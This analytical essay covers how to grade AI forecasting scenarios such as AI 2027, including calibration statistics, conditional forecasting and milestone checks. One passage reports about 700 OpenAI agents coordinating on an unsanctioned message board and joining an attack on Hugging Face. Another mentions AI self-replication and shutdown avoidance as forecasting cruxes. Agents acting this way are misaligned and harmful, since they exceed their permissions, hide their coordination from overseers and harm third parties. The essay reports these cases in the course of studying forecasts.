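*Introducing AI 2027* gives the most generous verdict on the 2021 essay, "He got it all right", but then lists export controls, Diplomacy and propaganda as exceptions. Its author was about to publish a scenario with Kokotajlo and had an obvious reason to promote Kokotajlo's record. Kokotajlo was the main source for the other assessment, although Collier raised many of the misses herself and said she took no pleasure in his accuracy.

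Neither assessment began with a complete list of predictions, so neither gives the share that came true. By contrast, each edition of the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the next edition grades every one. According to the report, its forecasts from 2018 to 2025 included 33 successes, 13 partial successes and 23 failures, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial successes. The report's own staff do the grading, but readers can see which predictions failed.

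A second difficulty is selection, because journalists in 2026 would interview someone whose scenario matched events, even if the match was luck. If 50 people had each written a five-year AI scenario in 2021, and each had an independent 5% chance of matching events this well by luck, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

This probably overstates the problem for Kokotajlo. Other writers were linking to his essay in 2021 and 2022, when most of its predictions were still unresolved, so it didn't become known only because its predictions came true. Detailed rival scenarios were also rare. Eli Lifland told Filan that he and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* partly because they knew of no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

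The links beneath the 2021 essay include other scenarios, such as "The next decades might be wild" (2022) and "What 2025 looks like" (2023), but nobody seems to have graded either as closely as Kokotajlo's. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", has received more attention. The forum post *Situational Awareness* is a two-year scorecard of his forecasts. It lists the conditions under which the grades would change, which makes it harder for the grader to change the standard later.

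Kokotajlo anticipated some of this in 2021, when he wrote that anyone who later used his errors against him should show a scenario of their own from the same year that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair answer to a critic who claims to have known better, but it doesn't establish whether Kokotajlo was skilled or lucky, because the lack of a better scenario may only mean that few people wrote one. The other stories from his workshop would make a good comparison, since their writers had much the same task at the same time.

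*AI 2027* largely avoids the selection problem. Thousands of people knew about it before its first year was over, so it would have been graded whether it did well or badly.

### Fifteen numbers and one pace

In February 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published its own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The assessment compares 15 numerical predictions with events and turns each comparison into a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress relative to the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means progress is exactly on schedule. If a scenario has a test score rising from 40% to 60% in six months and the real rise takes nine, the multiplier is 6/9, or 0.67.

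Some of the predictions did much better than others:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |
| Computing power | Several predictions | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
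| Speed-up of software research from AI | Several predictions | Behind |

Overall, the group put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, with a range of 58% to 66% depending on how it combined the figures. It averaged the items within each category, such as computing power, and then combined the categories. Combining the 15 items directly would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 items concern computing power, which was mostly on pace, and the group's method counts those seven as a single category.

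The group preferred categories because it thought that computing power was less informative than the abilities companies get from it. This is a sensible reason, and it led the group to the harsher grade for its own scenario. But another grader could defend the direct average, and the choice matters a great deal for the dates. In the story, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Stretching the time since April 2025 by each multiplier gives:

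| Multiplier | Start of this period | End of this period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (as written) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 0.84 (median of the items) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.75 (mean of the items) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 (the group's figure) | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 0.58 (lowest combined figure) | April 2028 | January 2030 |

The same 15 results can therefore give dates for the end of the story that are 18 months apart. All of these dates also assume a constant pace. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after allowing for this it moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

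The score for a single item can be just as sensitive to how it is graded. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model, counting only trajectories that matched the scenario's dates. But the graph they originally published contained an error, and compared with the trajectory it showed, the multiplier was 0.66. A reader who holds forecasters to what they published would use 0.66, while a reader who wants to test their model would use 1.04.

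The item on research speed raises a different problem, because the forecast was wrong about the level but may have been better about the growth. After *AI 2027* came out, a METR trial found that open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. By late 2025, its estimate had risen only to the level it had first assumed for the start of the story. The group told a reader that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh, since AI's contribution had grown a good deal during the year.

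The group also judged the story's descriptions and found most of them on pace. Agents that could book a trip or place an order appeared in 2025 but struggled to attract users, as the scenario had said, while specialised coding agents spread quickly. The race between companies was closer than expected, with the leader zero to two months ahead instead of three to nine. The group marked a passage about how companies train models to follow a written specification as correct but easy to predict, because it was already true at publication.

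An outside review had reached a similar result in autumn 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that nearly all the predictions for August had come true by the end of September and called the scenario about one month behind. August was only about four months after publication, so events took about five months to cover four, a multiplier of 0.8 compared with 65%. The review also described these predictions as the easiest to verify.

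### Later in 2026

Kokotajlo and his colleagues revised their forecasts several times over the rest of the year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates forward slightly. It also added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

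None of this was a second grading of the 15 items, and the list of AI Futures Project's posts up to 18 November doesn't include one. The nearest thing came on 10 November, after METR's investigation of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. The scenario doesn't reach that speed until about April 2027, so reality now seemed to be five months ahead on the measure that had been behind in February.

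Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. If METR is right, a forecast of 4% would have a Brier penalty of 0.92. The forecast concerned the beginning of a transition, which was not easy to predict even three months ahead, even for people who had studied the question for years.

The new estimate is uncertain, though. METR's central estimate of the total speed-up was 2 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and it attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. Raising 2 to the power of 0.8 gives about 1.7, which matches the estimate from Lifland and colleagues. The same calculation turns METR's range into 1.2 to 2.4, and at the bottom of that range the scenario might not be behind reality. Zvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at publicly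 released models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only with data from models that Anthropic had not released.

Naam draws the opposite conclusion from other companies' data. He found that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* implies. The scenario also has a demanding target on METR's benchmark, where its 2025 model has the 80% time horizon reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In May, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours. Reaching 120 hours by the end of December would take more than five doublings in under eight months, or one about every six weeks.

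By November 2026, *AI 2027* looked too slow on one measure and probably too fast on another. A single pace multiplier would have averaged the two and hidden the difference.

### Where the four later transitions stand

The February grade covers computing power, money, test scores and research speed, all of which were already changing when the authors wrote. Only research speed bears directly on a later transition. Even after seeing the 2025 results, the group thought the 2026 data would probably leave people unsure whether AI would begin to improve itself rapidly in 2027.

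An easy test for large organisations of agents is whether a company runs hundreds of copies of a model that communicate with one another. That test was met in 2026. METR reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A harder test is whether such a group can plan a long research project, divide it up, check the results and finish without human direction. *AI 2027* describes something closer to this, but there is much less evidence that agents can do it. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, and the median researcher's daily use in October was worth $2,400 at list prices, up 62% in a month. But OpenAI still describes people as central to its research.

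The prediction about online learning is more ambiguous. The scenario describes models as "frequently updated" by late 2025. The February grading counts this as on track because companies were releasing models more often and several versions of GPT probably grew out of the same base model. One reader, who had expected daily or weekly training on new information, objected and gave the prediction a B or B-minus. The scenario does describe daily updates by January 2027. There seems to be no public evidence that any company does this, though one could do it without telling anyone.

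A test of what the model can do would avoid that difficulty. *Hurtling through 2026* discusses a forecast that AI would learn to play the card game *Slay the Spire 2* as well as a top player with 50 hours' experience. The AI would get a similar amount of practice, but no guides to the game in its training data and no software designed for the game. AI agents can already play it, but apparently only with a great deal of specialised software, so the forecast remained open. The question could resolve clearly, but a model might pass by keeping good notes, without any change to its network, and people would then disagree about whether online learning had arrived.

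A leading model that reasons in lists of numbers, like the one in the story, would clearly count as a new architecture, but companies rarely publish their designs. In November, OpenAI released measurements of perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that the scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The scores improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. A new architecture could have caused this, but so could more computing power or better data. The test also used little text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact. The measurements therefore can't establish whether OpenAI adopted a new architecture.

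The intelligence explosion has the most evidence and the widest disagreement. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold that Anthropic set for itself. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it, so careful readers disagreed even though the criteria were set in advance.

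This is partly because few people have seen the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". One sceptic complained that METR's report was missing too much. Critics also questioned METR's independence, because it can investigate Anthropic only with the company's cooperation.

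Crossing the threshold would not show that an explosion had begun, either, because a useful tool could double speed once without any feedback loop. A stronger test is Lifland and colleagues' "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Nobody claims that AI has reached this point. The update's forecasters all now expect it to do so during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, but their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of it happening in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns that past data are noisy and that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can change the dates dramatically.

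### Fewer years, more transitions

This record gives some support to both of Kokotajlo's remarks to Collier, that *AI 2027* was easier because it covered fewer years and harder because it covered more transitions. The shorter period helped with the first part of the story. When he and his co-authors wrote it, companies were already building the data centres of 2025 and selling the early agents. Politics also had less time to change direction, as it did after 2021. The 2021 essay had five years to drift from events before its last chapter, whereas readers could correct the pace of *AI 2027* within a year.

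The extra transitions have made the remaining developments harder to predict and to check. Anyone with an internet connection could see in 2022 that chatbots had arrived, but METR had to investigate from inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up research there.

Kokotajlo told Collier that the first story's success should raise trust in the second by an amount that was "not zero, but not infinite either". To get some idea of the size, suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be good, with an 80% chance of getting each transition right, or poor, with a 40% chance. Before any results, she has a 22% chance of getting four transitions in a row right. If she gets the first three right, the chance that she is good rises to 89%, and her chance of getting the next four right rises to 37%.

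That calculation assumes that the next four transitions are as easy to foresee as the first three. If a good forecaster has only a 60% chance of getting each later one right, and a poor forecaster still has a 40% chance, the figure falls to 12%. It would be lower still if the forecaster was selected for success from many who tried, because three successes would then be weaker evidence of skill.

Collier thought that the more a forecast departs from anything in human history, the more sceptical she should be. She said that at almost any moment in the past, it would have been correct to predict that no Industrial Revolution was about to happen. Kokotajlo accepted that each added layer of speculation makes a story less likely, but he distrusted people's sense of what is far-fetched. He suggested that readers compare how strange the 2021 essay would have seemed to them in 2021 with how strange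 *AI 2027* seems now. The exercise is useful but hard to do honestly in 2026, when chatbots and agents have become ordinary. A better version would have asked people in 2021 to write down a probability for each step.

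## Testing calibration before the distant transitions arrive

Nobody can score forecasts of the later transitions yet. A forecaster's record on resolved questions might show whether to trust her probabilities, but the record must be long to reveal much about her calibration.

Suppose a forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, but such events happen 80% of the time. If she makes *n* independent forecasts, the share that come true will vary around 80% by chance. The typical size of that variation (the standard error) is √(0.8 × 0.2/*n*), or 0.4/√*n*. Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they treat it as real. For the gap between 70% and 80%, that means 2 × 0.4/√*n* = 0.1, so *n* = 64 forecasts.

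Suppose events given a 70% chance actually happen 80% of the time. Even a test with 64 forecasts will miss this error about half the time, because the observed share will often fall below 80%, too close to 70% to rule out chance. Telling 75% from 70% takes 300 forecasts. These numbers cover only one stated probability, so a forecaster who uses the whole scale needs many more.

### How much one scenario counts for

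The forecasts in a scenario aren't independent, because they share causes such as investment and chip supply. If any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This follows from the formula used earlier for the dates of successive transitions. A correlation of *r* between *n* forecasts multiplies the variance of their total, and so of their average, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Dividing *n* by this factor gives the number of independent forecasts that would carry the same information. With a correlation of 0.3, 50 forecasts carry as much information as about three independent ones (50/15.7).

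| Forecasts in the scenario | Effective number if *r* = 0.1 | If *r* = 0.3 | If *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Adding details to a scenario soon stops helping, because its effective number of independent forecasts can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between its forecasts. At a correlation of 0.3, matching 64 independent forecasts would take about 20 unrelated scenarios of 50 forecasts each.

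Nobody seems to have measured the correlation within Kokotajlo's scenarios, so 0.3 is only an illustration. At that correlation, 50 correct details in a scenario like his 2021 essay would amount to about three independent forecasts, and someone with an even chance on each would get all three right one time in eight. A reader who counted the details as 50 separate successes would wrongly rule out luck. The 15 measurements behind the pace multiplier for *AI 2027* would also be worth about three. A scenario that goes badly wrong is equally weak evidence that its author lacks skill.

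### Does skill on short questions carry over?

A forecaster can build a longer record by answering questions about elections, epidemics and oil prices, which share fewer causes, but it is then less clear what her record shows about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no existing record can validate a probability of human extinction from AI.

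Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction from AI to a sceptic. An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can combine data on small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the risk of large ones. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so the forecaster can only point to her track record on other questions. They don't think that record would transfer. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe her.

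Scores are also slow to reveal that a forecaster overstates rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. With true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, they calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. Their calculation assumes that the forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the chance variation would cancel, and their other assumptions imply that around 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. That is still about twice as many forecasts as Rethink Priorities had from all the PredictionBook users it studied.

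This is a serious objection to precise estimates of tiny risks, but it matters less for most transitions. If one person gives automated AI research a 20% chance by 2030 and another gives it 60%, about six independent cases would be enough to show whose estimate was better, but there is only one case. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of future skill at it, but they worry more about how people define the milestones. They agreed with the 96% chance that Metaculus users gave to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

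The best reply to them is that near-term questions can test the reasoning behind a distant forecast, as well as the person who made it. The imaginary announcement about aliens is unrelated to how the forecaster predicts elections. But someone who expects AI to speed up its own development should expect certain things to happen in the next year or two. If those things keep failing to happen, her reasoning is probably wrong.

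Suppose fast and slow AI progress seem equally likely, and some event next year has a 60% chance if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. If the event happens, fast progress becomes three times as likely as slow progress. If automated research by 2035 has a 70% chance under fast progress and a 10% chance under slow progress, the event raises the overall forecast for 2035 from 40% to 55%.

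This reply is sound when the two views disagree about something that will happen soon. If both had given next year's event a 60% chance, the result would not have changed the 2035 forecast of 40%. The AI Digest survey came close to this case, since respondents who expected human-level AI early forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it late. According to Epoch AI, 90% of all respondents expected machines to do every task by 2040, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, but the benchmark results hardly tested those beliefs. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, too, people's short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their forecasts of distant risks.

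A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little evidence to go on and recommends that policymakers use other ways of expressing uncertainty alongside probabilities.

### Questions that would change people's minds

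Researchers can look for near-term questions whose answers would change people's distant forecasts. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which events would change that estimate a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases given that an earlier one had happened. The answers formed a tree of conditional forecasts.

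McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen. From these estimates, the researchers calculated each question's "value of information", which reflects how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate of extinction risk.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening, and would lower her forecast to 6.2% if it did and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Her forecast would move by 18.8 points in the first case and 4.7 in the second, so she expects it to move by 7.5 points on average. An event that would greatly change her forecast but almost certainly won't happen has little value, because she expects to learn little from it.

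McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

But the popular questions were easy to beat, since the best of them was worth only 0.28% as much as learning whether AI would cause extinction. The best new question that would resolve by 2030 was worth about 3.6% as much. It asked whether AI systems would take away many people's rights, for instance by keeping 5% of a country's voters out of an election.

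These ratings come from only eight people, who made difficult judgements very quickly. They also measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they do once the answer is known. McCaslin and colleagues hope to check this from 2030. The method is also labour-intensive, since it took more than 20 interviews and a lot of careful question-writing.

In a related project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 11 AI sceptics, mostly superforecasters, worked with 11 experts concerned about AI risk for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, partly for reasons outside the project. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to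 pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their views of the risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would be reassured if it was no. For the typical pair of participants, researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points in their risk estimates by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

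The arithmetic of conditional forecasts helps explain why the figure is so small. If both sides think a crux equally likely, learning whether it happens will on average leave the gap between them unchanged, because each side's possible new forecasts average out to its present one. They can expect to move closer only if they disagree about how likely the event is, so that the outcome surprises one side more than the other. Most of the disagreement in the project was about what would follow the arrival of powerful AI, rather than anything due by 2030. Both groups thought powerful AI about 90% likely to arrive this century, but the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

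The two groups also found different questions informative. The concerned experts wanted to know about progress in AI safety, whereas the sceptics looked for lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests that a shared list of questions can miss the real disagreement, because people who see the world differently may divide it into different events. Whether their peers would change their minds did matter a great deal to both groups.

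### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasts with other people's forecasts when the outcome isn't yet known. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing accurate forecasters into two groups that work independently. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. The organisers can pay her as soon as the forecasts are in, even for a question such as how many people pandemics will kill over the next century.

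The risk is that everyone gives the same answer without researching the question. Karger and colleagues describe three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they agree. They could all say zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always researches questions thoroughly, their best chance of matching her is to do the same research, as long as it leads everyone to about the same answer.

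Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They offered prizes to one group for matching the outcomes and to another for matching the forecasts of a superforecaster panel. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for people trying to match outcomes, −0.52 for people trying to match superforecasters and −0.34 for the control group.

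Forecasters rewarded for predicting the superforecasters' answers did almost as well as those rewarded for matching outcomes, and both groups did better than forecasters with no incentive. When Karger and colleagues scored the whole range of each person's forecast, those predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than those trying to match outcomes, scoring −0.51 against −0.61 (lower is better).

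They then asked two teams of a dozen proven forecasters how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. They report that the teams converged on recommendations that still looked sensible in hindsight. But nobody could observe how many people would have died under policies that were not adopted, so this is weaker evidence than the first experiment.

Neither study shows that the method works for distant transitions. The questions in the first experiment resolved in under four weeks, and participants could look up plenty of relevant data. For a transition expected in 2040, more research may not bring forecasters closer to the truth, or even to one another. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the published medians from the persuasion tournament now give later forecasters an easy number to copy. Forecasts could then converge even if nobody had learned anything about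 the transition.

Reciprocal scoring can also penalize forecasters for original ideas. A forecaster who has read something that the other group hasn't should ignore it if she wants to match their median. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This is a good reply for articles, but it works poorly for new concepts. A forecaster who correctly foresaw an unfamiliar kind of technology would probably lose money by including it in her forecast.

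In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that the gains from methods like this may be modest and limited to the next one to five years. They argue that these gains would still be worthwhile because so many lives are at stake.

### Checking answers against each other

Coherence checks compare one person's answers to related questions. They need neither an outcome nor a second forecaster. Some of the rules are obvious. The chance of a transition by 2035 can't be lower than the chance of the same transition by 2030. Two transitions together can't be more likely than either one alone. Other rules take some calculation:

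P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens) + P(not A) × P(B if A doesn't happen)

Suppose a forecaster gives automated coding by 2028 a 60% chance. If it arrives by then, she gives automated AI research by 2030 a 50% chance, and if it doesn't, 5%. Her overall probability for automated research should be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 32%. If she gives 15% when asked directly, at least one of her four answers must be wrong.

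We can calculate in advance how much incoherence will worsen a forecaster's score, and correct for it without knowing anything about AI. If someone gives a transition a 60% chance of happening by 2030 and a 60% chance of not happening by then, their Brier penalties will total 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it happens. If they gave both 50%, the total would be 0.50 either way.

However, the check doesn't show which answer to change. If a single researcher gave both of AI Impacts' dates for full automation, the check would reveal the inconsistency but not which date was closer to the truth.

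Passing the check is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster can be coherent while believing that every transition is impossible or that they will all happen next year. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics were confident that powerful AI would arrive by 2100 but gave 2450 as their date for AI displacing humans. These forecasts don't contradict each other, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the long gap between them as something that needs explaining.

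### Forecasts that drift

A forecaster's answers should also be consistent over time. If she expects to give an event a 60% chance next month, she should already be giving it 60%. New information may move her forecast in either direction, but she shouldn't be able to predict which.

Forecasts can also move too much without drifting. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows that a rational forecaster's beliefs should, on average, move only as much as her uncertainty falls. Movement here is the sum of the squared changes in her probability. If her forecast on a yes-or-no question starts at *p*, the expected sum by the time the question resolves is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 50%.

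Each move between 50% and 70% adds 0.04 to the total, so after seven moves the total is 0.28 and the forecaster is still at 70%. That could happen once by chance, but if it happens on many questions, she is probably overreacting to news.

Two Metaculus questions show how hard it is to apply these rules to AI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median forecast of May 2027 in July 2025 and October 2027 by late October that year. For a fully general system, the median was July 2032 in August 2025 and April 2033 in a copy of the Metaculus page from February 2026.

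The figures for mid-2026 conflict. One copy of the Metaculus question list shows medians of September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI, but other reports give August 2028 and October 2032. With either set, the median for general AI first moved later and then earlier. The direction of the change for weakly general AI depends on which set is right.

A median date can move later even when forecasters update rationally. In July 2025, Metaculus users gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 28 December 2025, a 50% chance by May 2027, and a 75% chance by May 2030. When the December date passed without such a system, anyone with those beliefs had to rule out the earliest quarter of the possibilities. With no other news, their new median would have been the date by which they had originally given AI a 62.5% chance of arriving, which is about November 2028 if we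 interpolate linearly between May 2027 and May 2030. All the medians reported since then are earlier than that, which suggests that users also saw news that made them expect AI sooner.

A fair test would track the probability of AI arriving by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, because that probability shouldn't drift in either direction. But one question would provide only one case, and the people answering it change over time.

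Tracking the same people over time avoids the problem of a changing group. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* collects repeated forecasts from 15 sources, mostly individual researchers. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved their dates later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and only one person moved a date earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

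The direction changed twice, so this isn't steady drift. The sources probably moved together because they responded to the same news, and perhaps because the forecasters influenced one another, so 15 sources provide far fewer than 15 independent tests.

The comparison is also rough. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a fuller account of the same data, explains that the forecasters used different definitions of AGI and that its author had to guess at some of their ranges. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project separates its models' output from its members' overall forecasts. That distinction matters here because fixing an error can change a model's dates even if nobody has changed their mind.

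The forecaster who made the visualization sensed which way he would next revise his forecast, and took this as a reason to revise it immediately. Any forecaster can use the rule this way, although it doesn't show whether her present forecast is accurate.

### Working backwards from an end date

If a transition is due on a certain date, some changes should be visible before then. Ryan Greenblatt applied this idea to a forecast by Anthropic in a late 2025 analysis for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In March 2025, Anthropic had told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt thought this had about a 6% chance of happening on time.

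The prediction was too vague to score, so he first made it more precise. He took powerful AI to mean systems that could automate virtually all AI research, most scientific research that people can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI clearly couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction would be false. Anthropic had described its confidence differently in different places, so he assumed it meant about 50%.

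Anthropic had published hardly any intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt derived some from *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI reaches roughly this level in September 2027. He moved the date to March 2027 and judged that reality was about four months behind the story in October 2025. Events would therefore have to take only about 60% as long as in the scenario. The main milestones were:

| Date | Speed-up for research engineers | What AI can do |
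|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not given here | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not given here | Virtually all AI research |

Greenblatt expected the level in the March row to arrive around December 2026. He wrote that if the June milestones arrived on time, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. That implies he thought the milestones were about 2.8 times as likely if Anthropic was right as if it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% and accepted the same ratio would rise to 73%.

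By late 2026, the evidence was mixed. Greenblatt had extrapolated METR's trend to an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of the year, but METR measured a model slightly above that in May. The same model's 50% horizon was 16 hours or more. Greenblatt's rough rule was to halve METR's figure to estimate performance on real engineering tasks inside a company. That gives about eight hours, which would meet the March milestone slightly late but well before he expected.

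OpenAI's internal data suggest much slower progress. In October 2026, its agents still failed most four-to-eight-hour research tasks, but the September milestone required success on most tasks lasting many months.

Anthropic's progress could look faster than the timeline. Lifland and colleagues estimated in November that overall progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. Greenblatt had guessed that a speedup of that size would require engineers to be about ten times as productive, double his September milestone. But both estimates are uncertain, and the gains could have come from parts of research other than engineering.

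The prediction was still open in November 2026, but it looked doubtful. There was no public sign that any company would automate virtually all its research engineering by December, or all its AI research by February.

Greenblatt's method shows that people can learn something about a 2027 forecast in 2026, but it has two weaknesses. It assumes fairly smooth progress, so a forecast that had missed every milestone could still come true after a sudden breakthrough. Also, a critic wrote the milestones, and Anthropic could reasonably say it had never accepted them. It would have been better if the company had published its own.

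The choice of milestone matters too. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months of March 2025. Greenblatt thought this had not come true, but he also thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure, because AI can write most of the lines without making engineers much more productive. Some Anthropic employees estimated that AI sped up their work by only 20–40%.

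### Writing a forecast that others can test

Forecasters can make later checks easier by giving wider date ranges for later transitions. In the earlier example with a one-year average gap and a correlation of 0.5, an 80% range would extend about 0.8 years either side of the central date for the first transition, 2.4 years for the fourth and 4.6 years for the eighth. Real ranges should usually extend further on the late side, because projects more often run late than early. If a scenario gives equally wide ranges for every transition, its author has probably ignored how delays add up.

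For each step, the forecaster should give a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, and say what would make the question void, so that readers can see which step failed. She should also state whether the forecast assumes that people learn a condition holds or that they make it hold. Karger and colleagues give the example of deaths from COVID-19 if the government requires masks. A forecaster might expect more deaths with a requirement, even if she thinks masks save lives, because governments are more likely to require them in a bad outbreak. A forecast of accidents "if governments restrict AI" has the same ambiguity.

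Forecasts of trends and forecasts of transitions need separate scores. Suppose a forecaster makes 40 claims about trends and four about transitions, all at 90% confidence. If 36 of the trend claims and one of the transition claims come true, her Brier score is 0.09 for trends and 0.61 for transitions. Her combined score is 0.14, well below the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% throughout. A reader who saw only the combined score would think she had done well and miss the evidence that she was overconfident about transitions.
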